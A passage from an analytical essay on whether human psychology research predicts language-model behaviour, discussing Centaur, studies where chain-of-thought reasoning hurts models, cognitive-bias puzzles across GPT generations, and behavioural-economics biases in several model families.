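where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that a theory gives to the observed choices. Lower values are better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the formula was missing something predictable.

Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The AIC fell to 71.7, giving them an explicit theory that predicted as well as Centaur.

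This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless for explanation, because Centaur can show how much a theory leaves unexplained and where to look, even if it does not work as people do. The method could go wrong if Centaur's advantage came from predicting habits such as repeating the last key, since researchers would then be improving a theory of key presses. That does not seem to have happened here, because the missing pattern concerned the experts.

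In Whalen's report, *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, Binz says that other researchers need to validate Centaur and that this is "probably the worst version" there will ever be. The team plans to quadruple the training data and include a wider range of people. The wider range of people will probably matter more than the extra data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* found that successive doublings of the data improved the score by only 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

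### What follows for ordinary models?

Centaur closely matches people's individual choices, but it remembers far more than they do and often doesn't play the way they do. An ordinary model that refuses the $100/$50 coin flip as often as people do matches them much more loosely, so it is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. It wasn't trained on Psych-101, but its training text describes human choices and its raters may have preferred caution, so training could have rewarded the match, as it could have for Centaur.

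Suppose a model that shares the human mechanism will always show a certain bias, and that a given model has a 50 per cent chance of sharing the mechanism. If training rewards the bias, perhaps 90 per cent of models without the mechanism will show it too, so finding the bias raises the chance of a shared mechanism to only 53 per cent. If nothing in training rewards the bias, and only 10 per cent of models without the mechanism would show it, finding it raises the chance to 91 per cent.

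Researchers could use Psych-101 to look for such unrewarded matches. They could remove every game in which the number of remaining choices varies, train Llama on the rest and let it play one of the missing games. If the trained model explored more when it had more choices left, and the original Llama did not, the trained model could not simply have copied the effect from the records. Centaur did not show the effect even with the game in its training data, so a version trained without it would have to do better.

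## Can human research predict where a model will fail?

Centaur predicts what people do, but developers more often want to know what a new model will get wrong, preferably before anyone relies on it. Having a model write out its reasoning is a good test case because this usually improves its answers but sometimes makes them worse.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used research on people to predict where reasoning would do harm. Chain of thought should hurt a model if deliberation hurts people at the same task and the constraint that causes this also applies to the model. For example, if people deliberate badly because they forget half the facts, reasoning should not harm a model that has all the facts in its prompt.

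### Six tasks where thinking hurts people

Liu and colleagues took six such tasks from psychology and gave them to models from 2024, with and without reasoning. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. For the tasks on contradictions and apartments, it shows results for only one of three sets of problems.

| Task | Effect of deliberation on people | Proposed constraint | Binds the model? | GPT-4o, without → with reasoning |
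|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Worse at recognising valid strings of letters | Words describe statistical patterns badly | Yes | 87.5% → 64.4% correct |
| Faces | Worse at recognising a face after describing it | Words describe faces badly | Yes | 64% → 51% correct |
| Labels with exceptions | Slower to learn the labels | Explaining favours general rules | Yes | 2.9 → 12.5 rounds |
| Contradictions | Worse at noticing them after explaining how both statements could be true | No training in logic | No | 53% → 94% correct |
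| Tilting glasses | Less accurate than imagining the movement | Words replace a feel for movement | No, it has none to lose | 38% → 40% correct |
| Apartments | Worse choices | Limited working memory | No | 80% → 87% correct |

In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. Reasoning lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest gap, 36.3 points, was between two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 94 per cent answering immediately. Reasoning probably explains most of this gap, because GPT-4o's own accuracy on 440 problems fell from 94 to 62.5 per cent when it reasoned.

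In the original face experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber picked the right face out of eight 38 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who didn't. Liu and colleagues had models match a picture of a face to one of five others, all sharing traits such as hair colour and age group. All six models did worse with reasoning, although one of the drops could easily be due to chance.

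The model had to learn whether each of ten vehicles belonged to class A or class B. A clue such as "drives on glaciers" predicted the class of about eight of them, and the number plate identified each vehicle. The model guessed each vehicle's class, received feedback and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had done 15 rounds. With reasoning, GPT-4o needed 331 per cent more rounds than without it. It typically got stuck at eight out of ten, as it would if it kept applying the general rule.

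Results for the other three tasks were mixed. Reasoning greatly helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B spot contradictions, but it made Claude 3 Opus slightly worse at this. It made no significant difference in the tilting-glasses task, where the model had to choose the water level at which two glasses would spill at the same angle. That task had only 100 problems, so a difference under about 14 points would have been hard to tell from chance. In the apartment task, people had seen each of 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds, while the models received 320 statements that all stayed in the prompt. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on this task by 10 to 14 points.

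Across all the models, reasoning hurt performance in 17 of the 18 comparisons where the constraint was supposed to apply to the model, and in 13 of the 32 where it was not. These results would strongly support the second condition if Liu and colleagues had specified it in advance.

### Could the second condition fit any result?

The paper presents the constraints partly as expectations and partly as explanations of the results, so it is hard to tell how much of the second condition preceded the results. The condition is also flexible. Faces are hard to describe in words, so reasoning should hurt face recognition. Tilting water is also hard to describe, so by the same argument reasoning should hurt there too. Liu and colleagues argue instead that models have no feel for movement that reasoning could disrupt. But models have no human system for recognising faces either, so someone who had seen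 the opposite results could have explained them just as easily.

Two of the follow-up experiments test the proposed constraints more directly, and neither result fits them. In one, the five faces no longer shared a description, so words should have been enough to tell many of them apart. If reasoning lowers accuracy because words cannot distinguish similar faces, it should have done less harm here. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 29 points, from 61 to 32 per cent, compared with 13 points in the original task.

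In the other, Liu and colleagues replaced the number plates with a plate type, 0 or 1, that always matched the vehicle's class. Explaining helps people find simple rules, so reasoning should have helped here. GPT-4o learned the list in an average of 1.84 rounds when it answered immediately, but when it reasoned first, it failed to learn the list within seven rounds in 29 of 30 trials. Liu and colleagues take both results as signs that the effect is robust. The results do show that, but they also suggest that the harm has a different cause in the model than in people.

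One of GPT-4o's mistakes in the grammar task supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that all the example strings had seven letters, although several had five or six, and it rejected a valid string for having six. A person looking at the strings would be unlikely to make this mistake. It resembles the letter-counting errors described earlier more than overthinking.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the human findings had led them to harmful cases more often than chance would. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from an earlier study of reasoning on 378 combinations of models and benchmarks. No sample had as large an average loss as their own 50 results. This comparison tests only the first condition, because the 50 results include all six tasks. It also treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks. Three of them are drops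 of 23 to 39 points for Llama 3.1 70B on the apartment task, where the model often gave no answer after reasoning. The earlier study also included mathematics, where reasoning helps most, so many sets of non-mathematical tasks would probably have done worse than the study's average. A fairer comparison would use similar tasks in which deliberation does not harm people's performance.

### Did adapting the tasks change the results?

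Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may have caused the mismatches. This is most plausible for the apartment task, since the models could reread every statement. The prompt also described how much the tenant liked each quality, which left the model with little to do except add up the scores. A closer equivalent of the human task would show the statements one at a time and delete each before showing the next, so that the model had only its own notes. If reasoning then led to worse choices, this would suggest that limited memory makes reasoning harmful in models as well as in people.

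The changes could also have produced some of the matches. People described the robber from memory, 20 minutes after the video, whereas the models had the picture in their prompt throughout. Describing a face may interfere with a person's memory of it, but the models didn't need to remember the face.

A more basic problem with the apartment task is that deliberation may not hurt people's choices in it. The psychologist Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues looked for the effect in 2015 with 399 participants and did not find it. If the effect does not exist, the first condition fails and the rule yields no prediction about models. The improvement in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices would then not be evidence for the second condition.

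### Does the rule hold for newer models?

Nobody seems to have published a retest of the six tasks on models from 2026. More recent work confirms that reasoning can hurt performance, but often on tasks where research on people would not have predicted it. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant in a social situation, but hurt them on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics. People usually do better on trick questions when they stop to think, so the rule would have missed these failures. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule will miss some failures.

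*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models reasoned for longer when they failed at questions about what other people believe. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced these failures, so the reasoning itself seems to cause some of them, though harder questions may also take longer.

Familiarity with logic does not guarantee that reasoning will help either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with and without training for long reasoning. When their answers to a logic benchmark contained at least one flaw, such as an invalid inference, the ordinary models still reached the correct conclusion 25 per cent of the time and the reasoning models 11 per cent. In mathematics, the reasoning models recovered more often, at 41 per cent compared with 18 per cent for the ordinary models. These figures measure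 recovery from mistakes, not overall accuracy.

Some explanations of model failure do not draw on psychology. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), finds that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes this to a limit on the model's attention, and cites a rival view in which small errors accumulate. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and no later step repairs a mistake, the chance that all 50 steps in a chain are right is 61 per cent. Both explanations predict that long reasoning will reduce accuracy even on tasks where deliberation helps people.

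### How long does a match last?

Even a correct forecast may hold for only one generation of models. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new puzzles like the one about widgets for *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a study they later extended to GPT-4. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

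| | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 15% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The earliest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they mostly failed to understand the question. That answer became more common as models grew, reaching 21 per cent of answers in a mid-sized version of GPT-3. The trend ended with ChatGPT, so a researcher who had only the earlier models would have wrongly forecast that human errors become more frequent as models improve.

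ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually wrote out their working, but this doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 avoided the human error. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 still got 88 per cent right and gave the tempting answer only 10 per cent of the time. Size is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since ChatGPT was probably about as large as the GPT-3 model before it. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that post-training had improved or that the newer models had seen many similar puzzles. Seeing examples did help GPT-3. Two solved examples raised its accuracy on the widget-type puzzles from 2 to 92 per cent, although it could solve these just by repeating a number from the question.

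Questions about general knowledge showed the same rise and fall. When a question contained a mistake, such as asking where whales have their gills when they have none, 64 per cent of people overlooked it, and GPT-3 overlooked it in 72 per cent of cases. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake 88 per cent of the time.

### Preferences and beliefs changed in opposite directions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, whose current draft dates from January 2026, compared 12 models from four families. Each family contributed a large model, a smaller one and an older one:

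- GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo
- Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro
- Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

Every model answered 16 classic questions 100 times each. Six were about preferences: three parts of prospect theory, ambiguity aversion, impatience, and judging each gamble in isolation. The other ten were about beliefs and included the Linda problem, anchoring, overconfidence and the neglect of sample size. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as humanlike if it matched the mistake most people make.

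The table shows how the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: humanlike | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model instead of its predecessor | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large model instead of a smaller one | −33 | +22* | +24 | −16 |

*This change could be chance.

Gemini is the clearest example on the ten belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. On the six preference questions, Claude 2 mostly gave the human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

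The trend in preferences is too coarse to predict a particular choice. All four large models avoided ambiguity every time, but none ever gave the human answer to the question about distorted probabilities. On loss aversion, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never gave the human answer, while Claude 3 Opus did so 66 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88 per cent. The general trend would therefore have predicted loss aversion correctly for two of the four models. The tests also used only one or a few wordings for each bias, despite the hundred repetitions.

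Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made models' preferences more humanlike, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. Memory could also explain both trends, because the questions closely follow famous papers. Texts about the Linda problem usually give the correct answer, but those about gambles mostly report what people chose. Better memory would therefore make a model more rational in its beliefs and more humanlike in its preferences.

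Two less familiar tasks partly address this. In the first, models saw a graph of a fluctuating quantity and predicted its next values. People expect recent highs and lows to last longer than they do. The smaller models made the same error. The large models were close to correct when they predicted one step ahead, but they made the human error when they predicted five steps ahead or when the prompt described how the quantity behaved. People's forecasts are not affected by that description.

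In the second task, models saw share price charts and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show high returns. The large models came closer to this bias than the smaller ones, but the combined effect for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro was still slightly below zero, so these two did not show it. The size comparison is also doubtful for the GPT family, because GPT-4o, the "smaller" model, is newer than GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on a general knowledge test.

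The trend towards human preferences may already have reversed. Bini and colleagues asked models to choose first and explain afterwards, so the models could not reason in writing before they chose. The leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly followed expected value. These models faced different gambles, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the human pattern may have appeared and then disappeared, much as it did with the bat and widget problems.

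### Which corrections worked?

Bini and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4 points on questions about preferences and about 3 points on those about beliefs. Telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 4 points on questions about preferences and had no clear effect on those about beliefs.

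More detailed instructions did not make the models' answers more rational. On the three prospect theory questions, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt and found no significant improvement. When they replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell by 29 points and humanlike answers rose by 20.

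Bini and colleagues blame information overload. But the summary described how people choose, and such descriptions also made models more humanlike in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, so it may have had the same effect here. One could tell these explanations apart with an equally long summary of something irrelevant, which should do as much damage if overload is the problem.

### A forecast that could fail

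Suppose an investment firm wants a model to learn which of ten clients will accept a risky fund. Each client has a number, an age group and a few irrelevant details. Younger clients accept and older ones refuse, with two exceptions. The model guesses each client's answer, receives feedback and goes through the list again until it gets all ten right. Should the firm let the model reason before it guesses?

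People learn such lists more slowly when they explain the answers. The proposed cause is that explaining makes them look for a general rule and neglect individual cases.

Before making a forecast, the firm can check whether this cause exists in its model. The firm shows the model a complete record of the ten answers and asks it to reason about one of the exceptions. If the model answers according to age, the cause is probably present. If the model looks up the client's number, the cause is absent and the forecast under the rule is no harm. GPT-4o would probably have answered by age, since it stayed at eight vehicles out of ten even with every answer in its prompt. A newer model might look up the number, because even GPT-4o learned the list in two rounds once it was instructed to focus on the plates and check for earlier matches.

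If the cause is present, reasoning should increase the number of rounds by at least 50 per cent, and most of the extra mistakes should be on the two exceptions. Two further lists would help show whether the cause is right.

| List | If reasoning favours general rules | If long reasoning simply adds mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Age predicts eight answers out of ten | Slower, with mistakes about the exceptions | Slower, with mistakes about any client |
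| Age predicts all ten | As fast or faster | Slower |
| Nothing but the client's number predicts the answers | Little difference | Slower |

The forecast fails if reasoning adds less than 50 per cent to the number of rounds over 50 lists of the first kind. It also fails if the extra mistakes are spread evenly over all ten clients. In that case the firm would still be right to switch reasoning off for this task, but the research on people would give it no reason to do so for the next task.
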